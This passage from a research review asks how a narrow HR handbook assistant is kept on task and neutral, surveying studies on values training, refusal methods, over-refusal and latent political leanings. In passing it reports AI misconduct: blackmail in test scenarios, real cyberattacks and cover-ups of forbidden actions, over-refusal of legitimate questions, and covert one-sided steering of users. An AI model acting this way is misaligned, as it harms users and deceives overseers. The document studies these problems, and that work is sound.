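These results are good evidence for teaching reasons, but they don't settle the argument with the conformists. Nobody trained a comparison model on well-explained reasons to obey. The instructions that produced the best responses to test-like dilemmas told the AI to oppose deception, keep to established rules and leave the final decision to humans. They mix values with deference, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Blackmail is also a morally easy case, and the study gives no reason to think that a model that has learned not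 to blackmail engineers will handle diversity targets any better.

It is also unclear how far the values had become the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as did even the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model hadn't fully identified with the character they were training. If so, a model can stop acting on its values in an unfamiliar setting, much as it can stop being obedient.

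### Training that does not carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, he said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions actual misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

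The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and reported the ones that worked best, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Kutasov's team also used a few tests and mostly small and mid-sized models, and found that their most direct method did not generalize. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reasons well about one set of dilemmas will behave well in another.

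This weakens the case for values, since values that generalise badly offer little protection. It doesn't help the case for pure conformity much, because a developer has to train conformity too, and it may generalise just as badly. It is a reason to prefer designs that expose the model to fewer unfamiliar situations.

### Whose judgment the user gets

Users might not welcome a model's values even if those values carried over perfectly. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* that when a question about what people should do has no agreed answer, the main danger is that a model steers people to a conclusion when it could have helped them reach their own, not that it gets the answer wrong. Better values don't remove this danger, and may increase it if they make the model more persuasive.

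*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) draws on the older philosophical debate about paternalism, the limiting of people's freedom without their consent for their supposed good. *Soft* paternalism protects people from harm they would suffer through ignorance, while *hard* paternalism overrides what they want even if they understand the consequences. Suppose the employee who missed the promotion decides to resign and asks how much notice she must give. If the assistant makes sure she knows she would lose her annual bonus before it explains the procedure, that is soft paternalism, and she may be grateful. If it withholds the notice period because it considers resignation a mistake, that is hard paternalism.

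Hofmann doesn't claim that paternalism is always wrong, and leaves it to be judged case by case. But paternalism is harder to challenge when it comes from software, because there is no parent figure to question and the user can't easily tell whose interest the advice serves. The company that runs the handbook assistant, for example, might save a lot of money if the employee stayed.

Defenders of giving an assistant values can reply that respect for people's choices is itself a value. *SIGMA* (2026) proposes training models from a written specification, and the specification it includes tells the model to make risks clear and then respect the user's decision, since the user has to live with the result. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* would have an assistant raise an ethical point that someone has missed, without pressuring them. An assistant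 that only conformed would have no objection to pressuring people, so it would talk them out of resigning if the company told it to.

This is a good reply in principle, but current models don't live up to it. In the same experiments by Pradhan and colleagues, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46 per cent of the time when the model's own forced choice went against it, and 16 per cent when the forced choice agreed with it. Of the critical replies, 85 per cent never mentioned that the model had a view. Some users may have needed to hear the objections, but they would have been better able to judge them if they had known the model's view.

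Milli and colleagues propose a different remedy, *simulation-augmented generation*, in which the model reports other people's judgments. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether a country should have compulsory military service. The model picks a suitable population, such as the user's country, and asks simulated members what matters most to them. Some might mention the need for defence and others what conscripts give up. The model then combines the replies and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

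For the employee's question, the population could be the company's staff, women in the industry or the whole country, and each might give a different result. The user may be able to change the population, but the developer still chooses the default. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, concedes that its own opt-in settings have the same problem, since defaults and labels can steer people too. The simulations would also have to be accurate, and need little enough time and computing power to run during a conversation.

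### One company's values for everyone

A careers adviser who tends to favour reporting dishonest colleagues might see a few hundred people a year, and other advisers will lean the other way. A popular assistant with the same tendency pushes everyone who asks in the same direction. Pradhan and colleagues fear that opinion could slowly become more uniform around whichever model people use.

Anthropic's written values matter a great deal because, according to a commentary in Lawfare, a site about law and security, the values in Claude's constitution take precedence over any other instructions or policies from Anthropic or a user. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticizes the document for leaving its ethical terms undefined, and recommends basing them on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Outsiders could then argue from a text that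 Anthropic didn't write. Disagreements would remain, though. Fisher and colleagues found that Claude gave several perspectives on human rights questions that they thought it should answer directly.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes a more optimistic case, arguing that the best models give more sophisticated and sensible answers to moral problems than most people would. That may well be true, and such answers help people who have nobody wise to ask. But people don't agree on what makes an answer to a contested question sensible, so good advice on average doesn't remove the doubt about whether a company has the authority to take sides for its customers.

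### How much of this applies to a narrow assistant

Anthropic doesn't apply its own argument to every system. It wrote the constitution for its general-access Claude models and says that some models it builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it. *Teaching Claude Why* also suggests that the training a model needs depends on how it is used. According to the paper, safety training based almost entirely on conversations was good enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use tools and act.

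The handbook assistant only answers questions about a known set of rules, so it rarely has to improvise, and if its training fails, the damage is limited to what it writes. The first and third premises against conformity therefore have much less force here. Restricting the job also serves some of the same purposes as giving the assistant values, without relying on training to carry over to new situations.

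The assistant still needs a few values. Suppose the company instructs it to tell pregnant employees that they have no right to return to their jobs, in a country where they do. An assistant that only conforms will tell them so, and some will believe it. Honesty would be enough to prevent this, and people who disagree about diversity targets can agree that the assistant should be honest. In most cases the company wouldn't have to add honesty, because it would be building on a general model whose developer had already tried to make it honest. Training the honesty out to get a more obedient product would risk the spread of indifference described in the second premise.

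None of this requires the assistant to have a view on the targets. Values would matter more if the company let the same system rank applicants and send out rejections. It would then meet cases nobody foresaw. An applicant might explain a career gap by describing an abusive marriage, for example, and a rule about gaps may serve her badly. Good values would help the assistant notice this, but it would then also be deciding, on the company's behalf and without anyone seeing, how much her explanation should count.

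## How an assistant is confined to its task and taught to decline

The general language model behind a handbook assistant will also write poems, fix code and discuss abortion unless something stops it. The company can write instructions, put a filter in front of the model, train it to decline, or try to remove the abilities the job doesn't need. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but mostly on questions unrelated to the assistant's job. A question about whether the diversity targets are fair is harder to screen out, because the targets are in the handbook.

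### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt for a narrow assistant typically describes the assistant's role, lists what it may and may not discuss, and supplies a stock reply for everything else. The prompt takes little effort to write and the company can change it in minutes, but how well the model follows it depends on the model's training.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well assistants keep to their assigned task. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for human resources, and gave each 50 questions that it should answer. They also asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first in their original wording and then reworded to look like part of the assistant's job. On average, the open models accepted about 92 per cent of the on-topic questions but refused only about 64 per cent of the off-topic ones in their original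 wording. Some models refused far fewer once the questions were reworded. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, the refusal rate fell from 70 per cent to 4 per cent.

The best commercial models did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95 per cent of each kind while accepting nearly every legitimate question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 99 per cent of each. GPT-5 refused 98 per cent of the plain questions but only 63 per cent of the reworded ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, refused only 8 per cent of the plain ones. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a company that picks a small model to save money should still test it before relying on instructions to keep it on task.

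Stronger wording helps some models but makes others refuse legitimate questions. After each user message, Lei and colleagues added a reminder to go back to the system prompt. This raised Llama 3.3's refusals of reworded questions from 4 to 85 per cent, and the model still accepted 98 per cent of legitimate questions. The same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions from 97 to 57 per cent. Adding examples to the prompt is another easy improvement. In *ELOQ* (2024), a test using out-of-scope questions about news articles, two worked examples substantially raised every model's accuracy.

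These figures are weak evidence of how models handle contested questions. Lei and colleagues left out exam categories such as moral disputes because they wanted questions with factual answers that wouldn't draw out opinions. A model that reliably refuses to do physics homework may still tell the employee that the targets are fair.

### Telling a model to be neutral

A company might try to keep an assistant's opinions in check by adding an instruction such as "be neutral". Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tried this on an easily measured bias, a model's preference for itself. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In the hiring task, the candidate's profile praised one AI model and dismissed a rival. They told each model in the system prompt which AI it was, sometimes falsely.

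Overall, the models favoured the option linked to the identity the prompt had assigned 65.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The differences in average rating were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they could change the order of two similar candidates.

Lehr and colleagues then repeated half the experiments with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The rate fell to 64.9 per cent. The bias was unchanged in five of the six repeats and slightly smaller in the other.

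A likely explanation is that the instruction gives the model nothing definite to do. It can obey "don't discuss football" just by recognising the topic, but to obey "be unbiased" it would have to notice that a rating of 5.2 should have been 5.0. The experiment concerned brand loyalty, and political leanings may respond differently. Phan and colleagues found that a longer passage on even-handedness did make answers more balanced, though less helpful. Still, a company whose assistant ranks applicants shouldn't treat a line about neutrality as a safeguard.

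### Screening questions with a classifier

A *classifier* is a separate program that screens each question before it reaches the assistant and sends unsuitable ones to a stock reply or a person. Ready-made classifiers rarely screen for exactly what a company needs to exclude. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3, a safety filter, flags election content only when it gives false information about how elections work. It has no category for political persuasion, let alone for opinions on diversity targets. So the company has to collect examples and train its own classifier.

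One way to confine an assistant to its task is to add a probe, a small network that classifies requests using the model's internal activity. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) averaged the activity in each layer as the model read a request, joined the averages and trained the probe to label the result "accept" or "reject". In one test, the probe rejected 91 per cent of out-of-scope requests of kinds not in its training examples, but also 19 per cent of legitimate requests. Running it adds some computing to every request.

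Even a much more accurate filter makes many mistakes if contested questions are rare. Suppose the handbook assistant receives 10,000 questions, of which 200 are contested. The filter catches 95 per cent of the contested questions (190) and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of the rest (294).

| | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
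| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The filter classifies about 97 per cent of all questions correctly, but 294 of its 484 refusals, or about 61 per cent, are mistakes. Ordinary questions outnumber contested ones 49 to 1, so wrongly blocking a small share of them produces more refusals than correctly blocking most of the contested ones. To bring mistakes down to one refusal in ten without catching fewer contested questions, the company would have to wrongly block only about 0.2 per cent of ordinary questions, instead of 3 per cent.

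A slower, more careful model could reduce these mistakes by reviewing only the 484 blocked questions. If it released 90 per cent of the ordinary ones and kept 95 per cent of the contested ones blocked, about 29 ordinary questions and 180 contested ones would stay blocked, and wrongly blocked questions would fall to about 14 per cent of refusals. About 20 contested questions would get through in total. The calculation assumes that the second model doesn't make errors on the same questions as the first, which is optimistic, since the same wording will cause errors in both.

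If the filter passes blocked questions to human resources, 294 employees wait a day to find out about their leave. If it instead returns "I can't discuss that", some of them will give up.

### Training a model to decline

Fine-tuning trains the model itself to decline. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) describes training data meant to keep chatbots on topic throughout a conversation. The researchers had a language model generate 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as banking and health, and write chatbot instructions for each scenario. The model then wrote two conversations per scenario that followed the instructions, 1,080 in all. For each conversation, it also wrote five distractors, which are off-topic user messages, and chose where to insert them. The correct response to a distractor was always a stock apology saying that the chatbot could answer only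 questions about its scenario.

Before this training, the group's own 43-billion-parameter model declined 23 per cent of machine-written distractors in a field outside the training data. Afterwards it declined 99 per cent. Distractors written by people were harder, and the untrained model declined only 10 per cent of them. A version trained on conversations written by GPT-4 declined 75 per cent, and one trained on conversations written by Mixtral, an open model, declined 95 per cent.

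The second version scored higher but refused about 3 per cent of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5 per cent for the first, and about one in five of its refusals was a mistake. Its error rates were almost the same as those of the imaginary filter above, but its refusals were more often right than the filter's because about 11 per cent of the test messages were off topic, compared with 2 per cent in the filter example.

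The distractors written by people were harder because they were closer to the subject. After a chatbot has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good novel is plainly off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. Sreedhar and colleagues had only 20 conversations with human-written distractors, all about banking, so the percentages are rough.

Yunis and colleagues compared several ways of training Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on legitimate requests paired with good answers and out-of-scope requests paired with the reply "I cannot answer that." *Preference training* gave it both replies to each request and trained it to favor the better one. A third method, *Circuit Breakers*, pushes the model's internal activity for out-of-scope requests away from its original pattern, which disrupts the usual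 answer, while keeping its activity for legitimate requests the same.

The table shows the results when the model's job was a mixture of language tasks, such as summarising and judging the tone of a review. The familiar out-of-scope requests were of kinds included in training (mathematics and working out what a program does), while the unfamiliar ones were of other kinds. All the methods also used a system prompt.

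| Method | Legitimate requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone on unfamiliar requests, because the model had learned to decline only mathematics rather than everything outside its job. Fine-tuning worked much better when Yunis and colleagues included more kinds of out-of-scope request in training, and they recommend it wherever varied examples are available. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since most of the methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. Circuit Breakers needed less variety but much careful adjustment.

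Developers can also *steer* a model while it runs, without retraining it. Lei and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity under its real instructions and again under reversed ones, which told it to reject legitimate questions and accept the rest. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activity as it answered. For banking and medical-appointment assistants built on three fairly small models, this raised a combined score for accepting and refusing correctly by 3 to 17 points out of 100. They had to search for the best layer and strength each time. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that steering balanced refusal and over-refusal better than competing methods did in models that handle images as well as text.

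Training a model to decline costs more than prompting it to, and a company has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new base model. The training can also have side effects on the model's opinions. Trained refusal can be undone, and a model that declines at first may answer later in the conversation.

### Making the model itself narrower

With all of these methods, the model still has its general abilities. A company could instead try to build a model that lacks the abilities its task doesn't require. It could train a small model from scratch on filtered data about one subject. It could use *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's predictions on the chosen task. Or it could use *pruning*, which deletes the parts of a large model that contribute least to the task and then retrains the rest.

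Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give a reason why filtered data may not be enough. They trained small networks to determine whether 16 particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. When the training also included four easier versions of the task, each using four of the digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task by building on the easier ones. Of 40 networks trained only on the full task, none learned it, even after two billion examples.

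Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. A handbook assistant does seem to need broad training first, though, because a model that had read only staff handbooks would probably have trouble with an employee who writes "boss says no to my hols, can he do that?"

Pruning has a different problem, because a network doesn't store each skill in a separate place. When the researchers deleted as much of the small networks as they could while preserving one skill, they could often still recover some of another skill they had meant to remove. An extra round of training that pushed the connections of whole neurons towards zero solved this in the small networks.

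They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to predict Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning did better than distillation or training from scratch. But after some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. If the model's knowledge of Python had been stored separately from everything else, the choice of parts should have mattered.

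Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the pruned language model had lost its other abilities, so it is unknown whether pruning a model for handbook questions would remove what it has learned about affirmative action. A company wouldn't want to remove all of that knowledge, because an assistant has to understand "discrimination" to explain the grievance procedure.

### Which requests a model should decline

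Before training a model to refuse, a developer needs a list of what it should refuse. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanising requests as well as unsafe ones. A humanising request treats the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, says a model should abstain if the question has no answer or is too vague, if the model doesn't know enough, or if answering would conflict with human values. It counts requests for personal opinions as conflicts with human values, alongside threats to safety and privacy.

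Contested questions are hard to sort into these lists. "What do you think of our diversity targets?" is clearly a request for an opinion, but "Are our diversity targets fair?" is phrased like a factual question, such as "Are our offices open on Friday?", and a model trained to spot requests for its opinion may answer it. Training examples therefore need to include contested questions that don't mention the model.

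The survey also describes five ways to abstain. A model can say that it can't help, dispute the question, give several perspectives without preferring one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or say that it doesn't know. Giving several perspectives would help the employee most, but developers often train models on a single stock refusal, as both Sreedhar's and Yunis's groups did, because it is easy to produce and count.

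Refusal training can easily make a model refuse too much. According to Wen and colleagues, Brahman's group found that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on refusals caused this problem and also made the model forget some of its general abilities. Training a small set of added weights instead, a technique called LoRA, reduced both problems. Preference training can also help by showing the model cases in which answering is better than refusing. Researchers disagree about whether a model that has learned to abstain on one subject will also abstain on others.

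Training for other purposes can weaken abstention. *AbstentionBench* compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less often on average, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt reversed some of the decline. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The test included questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint, but most were unanswerable for other reasons, such as missing information.

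### Over-refusal and partial answers

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the assistant should have answered. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that a model declines, such as an employee's question about how to kill a frozen program. XSTest, one of the standard tests, has 250 safe prompts that contain words or topics associated with harm. OR-Bench is a larger test that uses automatically generated prompts, and FalseReject supplies training examples for reducing over-refusal.

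None of these tests was made for contested questions, so the handbook company would need its own. It could collect harmless questions that contain the words "diversity", "fair" or "discrimination", such as "Is there a fair way to split the Christmas shifts on the rota system?" or "Who do I tell about discrimination?" If the assistant declines them, it has learned to avoid the words themselves, even in questions that don't ask it to take a side.

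OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in 2025, partly because the old one depended so much on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to judge whether a user's intent was harmful. The model answered one prompt in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

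The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on judging the answer instead of the user. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a *safe completion* that gives only general information, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. It is then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward is the product of two scores, as in Phan and colleagues' training, but here the scores are for safety and helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with useful references scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer.

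OpenAI compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The comparison included a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and substantially more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the refusal but steering the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

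The same idea suits the employee's question. The assistant can explain the targets and the arguments on each side, and leave out only the verdict. A developer could build a similar reward by replacing the safety score with a score for withholding a verdict. But a general answer about fireworks is safe because it omits the dangerous details, whereas an answer about the targets can omit the verdict and still favor one side through the facts it includes. The judge would also have to check for that bias.

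### Why the usual scores don't work

For factual questions, researchers often describe abstention with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the handbook assistant answers 80 of 100 questions about leave and gets 4 wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 4 ÷ 80, or 5 per cent. If the company told it to answer only when it is more confident, it might answer 60 and get 1 wrong, which would lower coverage to 60 per cent and selective risk to about 1.7 per cent. Each confidence threshold gives a different pair of numbers, and the company can choose the pair it prefers.

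The question "Are our diversity targets fair?" has no correct answer to compare the verdict with, so nobody can calculate the risk. Wen and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by labelling some questions in advance as ones the system should decline and counting every answer to them as an error. The result then depends on who labelled the questions, and a system that refuses everything scores perfectly on those questions. It also isn't clear whether a balanced summary counts towards coverage, since it gives the employee an answer but no verdict.

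Confidence thresholds also fail because they let a model give a verdict when it leans firmly to one side and make it abstain when its answers are split, which is roughly the opposite of what the company wants. If a model answers that the targets are fair in 990 of 1,000 attempts, the usual measures rate it as very confident, so the threshold lets the verdict through. If it gave that answer only 500 times, it would abstain.

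Evaluations would be more informative if they separately reported how often an assistant gives verdicts on contested questions and how often it refuses ordinary ones. Surveys like Stray's can also show whether people on each side think the assistant's summaries treat them fairly.

### Contested questions inside the assistant's own subject

Narrowing an assistant's task doesn't keep out contested questions when they are about the one subject it has to cover. An employee might ask a handbook assistant how the diversity targets work, whether they are legal, whether they have worked, and whether they are fair. All four questions are on the same topic and use nearly the same words. A topic filter that blocks "diversity" would stop her from reading a policy that applies to her, and one that allows it would let through the question about fairness. A benefits office would have the same trouble with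 questions about whether its penalties are just, and a clinic with questions about abortion.

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that refuses to write manipulative or targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same election. (This policy is stricter than that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which want their general assistants to write one-sided political pieces on request.) The group had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write refusals to about 40,000 requests for such persuasion. On the first attempt, it failed to produce a usable refusal for 20 per cent of them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2 per cent.

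Training on these refusals raised the model's refusal rate for political persuasion from 9 to 85 per cent. It also raised over-refusal on XSTest, which isn't about politics, from 2 to 74 per cent. The model had learned to refuse almost anything that looked risky. Adding examples of harmless requests with proper answers reduced over-refusal, especially when the model had written the answers itself. In one comparison, replacing another source's answers with the model's own cut over-refusal from 15 to 5 per cent.

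The most useful addition was a set of harmless requests that the model should answer, each similar to one it should refuse and on the same subject. The researchers generated these requests and trained the model on both kinds. In a test on 1,539 new pairs, wrong refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while correct refusals of the others fell only from 92 to 88 per cent.

If employees asked the handbook assistant 200 factual questions about the targets and 200 about whether the targets are fair, at those rates it would decline about 8 of the factual questions and 175 of the fairness questions. A topic filter could only block all 400 or none. The rates may not carry over, since the study covered one subject and mainly one small model, and a request for propaganda may be easier to recognise than a request for a verdict. The method is still the most promising one for this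 problem, because the paired examples teach the model to distinguish between questions on the same topic.

Somebody has to write the pairs, and López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary between questions to answer and questions to decline a normative choice, not an objective truth. For example, personnel records can answer part of "Have the targets worked?", but the rest depends on what counts as success. If the company labels the question as one to decline, employees don't get the figures, but if it labels the question as one to answer, the assistant may choose a definition of success for them. A third label, for questions that call for a partial answer, would let the assistant give the figures for each definition and leave the choice to the employee.

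## Whether a silent assistant still has views that shape its help

Suppose the training works, and the handbook assistant explains the diversity targets without ever saying whether they are fair. The company still doesn't know whether the assistant has no view or is withholding one. The difference hardly matters to employees who only ask about fairness, but it could matter a great deal to an employee who wants help deciding whether to appeal a promotion decision, or who asks for research on whether targets work. An unstated leaning might still affect which arguments the assistant emphasizes and which studies it picks.

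### One model before and after post-training

In 2024, Meta released two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version also went through post-training. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the two to find out what happens to a model's partisan leanings when training makes its answers balanced.

The comparison relied on a probe from Tam's earlier work. Tam had recorded the Instruct version's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and looked for the direction that best separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers, the probe would score a Republican tweet higher than a Democratic one about 93 or 94 times in 100.

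Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, some political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others not, such as one about the best way to cook a steak. The base version's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The Instruct version's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4, so post-training narrowed the range more than fourfold. A few extreme sentences account for much of the base version's range, but the standard deviation, which depends less on them, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

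The text changed in the same way. The base version completed a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them a good idea and a legal duty, and completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster. The Instruct version described both policies without taking a side, and Tam found its answers balanced on every political prompt. Because the base version leaned left on one sentence and right on the other, it may have had no consistent lean for the Instruct version to lose. It seems to have learned how different partisans write, and to continue in whichever style the opening words suggest.

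Tam also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and found five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. These five were occasionally active in the base version but stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct version.

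Tam also artificially added some of these features to the models' activity while they wrote. When Tam turned up the feature for attacks on Biden, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the Instruct version kept describing their aims. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place and severed its connection to the text. "Severed" may be too strong, because in the earlier work, pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. Tam suspects that a long conversation in which users reveal their politics could have a similar effect, but didn't test this.

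The study covers one small, old model, and the probe came from the Instruct version, so nobody can safely read the base version's scores as left or right. The probe also falsely flagged the Instruct version as leaning Republican, with an average score of 0.169, although its text was balanced. Tam traced about two-thirds of this score to a constant inherited from the average tweet. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to numbered points and formal, well-sourced prose, which Republicans in the sample happened to use more. A company that ran such a probe on its handbook assistant could mistake its use of lists for conservatism.

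On this evidence, the ability to write as a partisan survives post-training. Any assistant that can summarise both sides of the argument about targets needs some such ability. Researchers have mostly used forced-choice questions to show that an assistant also leans towards one side.

### Whether forced choice creates the opinion it records

Many reports that language models lean left are based on questionnaires. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using this test on language models used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four answers.

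Röttger and colleagues gave the statements to ten models without any such pressure. Five of the models never or almost never picked an answer, and even the most compliant one didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. The model said it couldn't express an opinion in 95 of them, argued both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful prompts, one of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models then picked answers, but others, including GPT-4, mostly did not. Röttger and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify drawing conclusions about a model from a side it takes only under this kind of pressure.

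The answers also depended on trivial details. Rewording the opening question moved GPT-3.5 further on the test's chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and the small model Mistral 7B write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements, again telling them to take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its prose. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement, so the pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with questionnaires than a change of political opinion.

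Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing evidence that models lean the same way across questionnaires, though it concedes that fixed answers don't capture open-ended reasoning. That agreement is weaker support if the questionnaires all leave out the neutral answer. Tam suspects that the reported left lean may be an artefact of the format. The format can't fully explain the lean in newer models, because most of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned somewhat to the left when it answered freely in the replication of the *Washington Post*'s test.

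The most ambitious case for forced choice is about consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to cancel out any preference for a letter. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of scores. In their method, each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

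Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1, so the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted such scores better and contradicted themselves less. A model contradicts itself if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On 150 American policy proposals, the models' scores clustered closely together, in line with earlier reports of a left lean.

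Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives across countries, using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. Other models also often choose a neutral answer when one is offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers. The models gave one of these answers in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

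Khan and colleagues think the test itself produced GPT-4o's ranking. They don't regard such tests as fundamentally invalid, because they used a different calculation from Mazeika and colleagues and warn that their own experiments are also narrow. Their result also has another explanation. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that the same model may deny having any preference when asked directly, and post-training could easily teach a model to answer that all lives are equal. "No preference" would then be another abstention, and it wouldn't show whether the model had a view.

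Consistent choices don't prove that a model has values. A program that always picked the country whose name comes first in the alphabet would be consistent without valuing the people who live there. A better test is whether a model's forced choices predict what it does when it isn't forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the option that had scored highest in their forced choices. That is some evidence of a stable preference, though naming a painting is still close to answering a survey.

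### Preferences that don't change the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, moved further from the survey format. They first reproduced the consistent choices in seven newer models, with scores that predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the models that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, or low. AI judges compared the pieces written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without seeing the promise.

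Pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, because the models' pieces won 76.8 per cent of comparisons when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. The promises did have some effect on the models, because pieces written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against pieces written with no cause attached.

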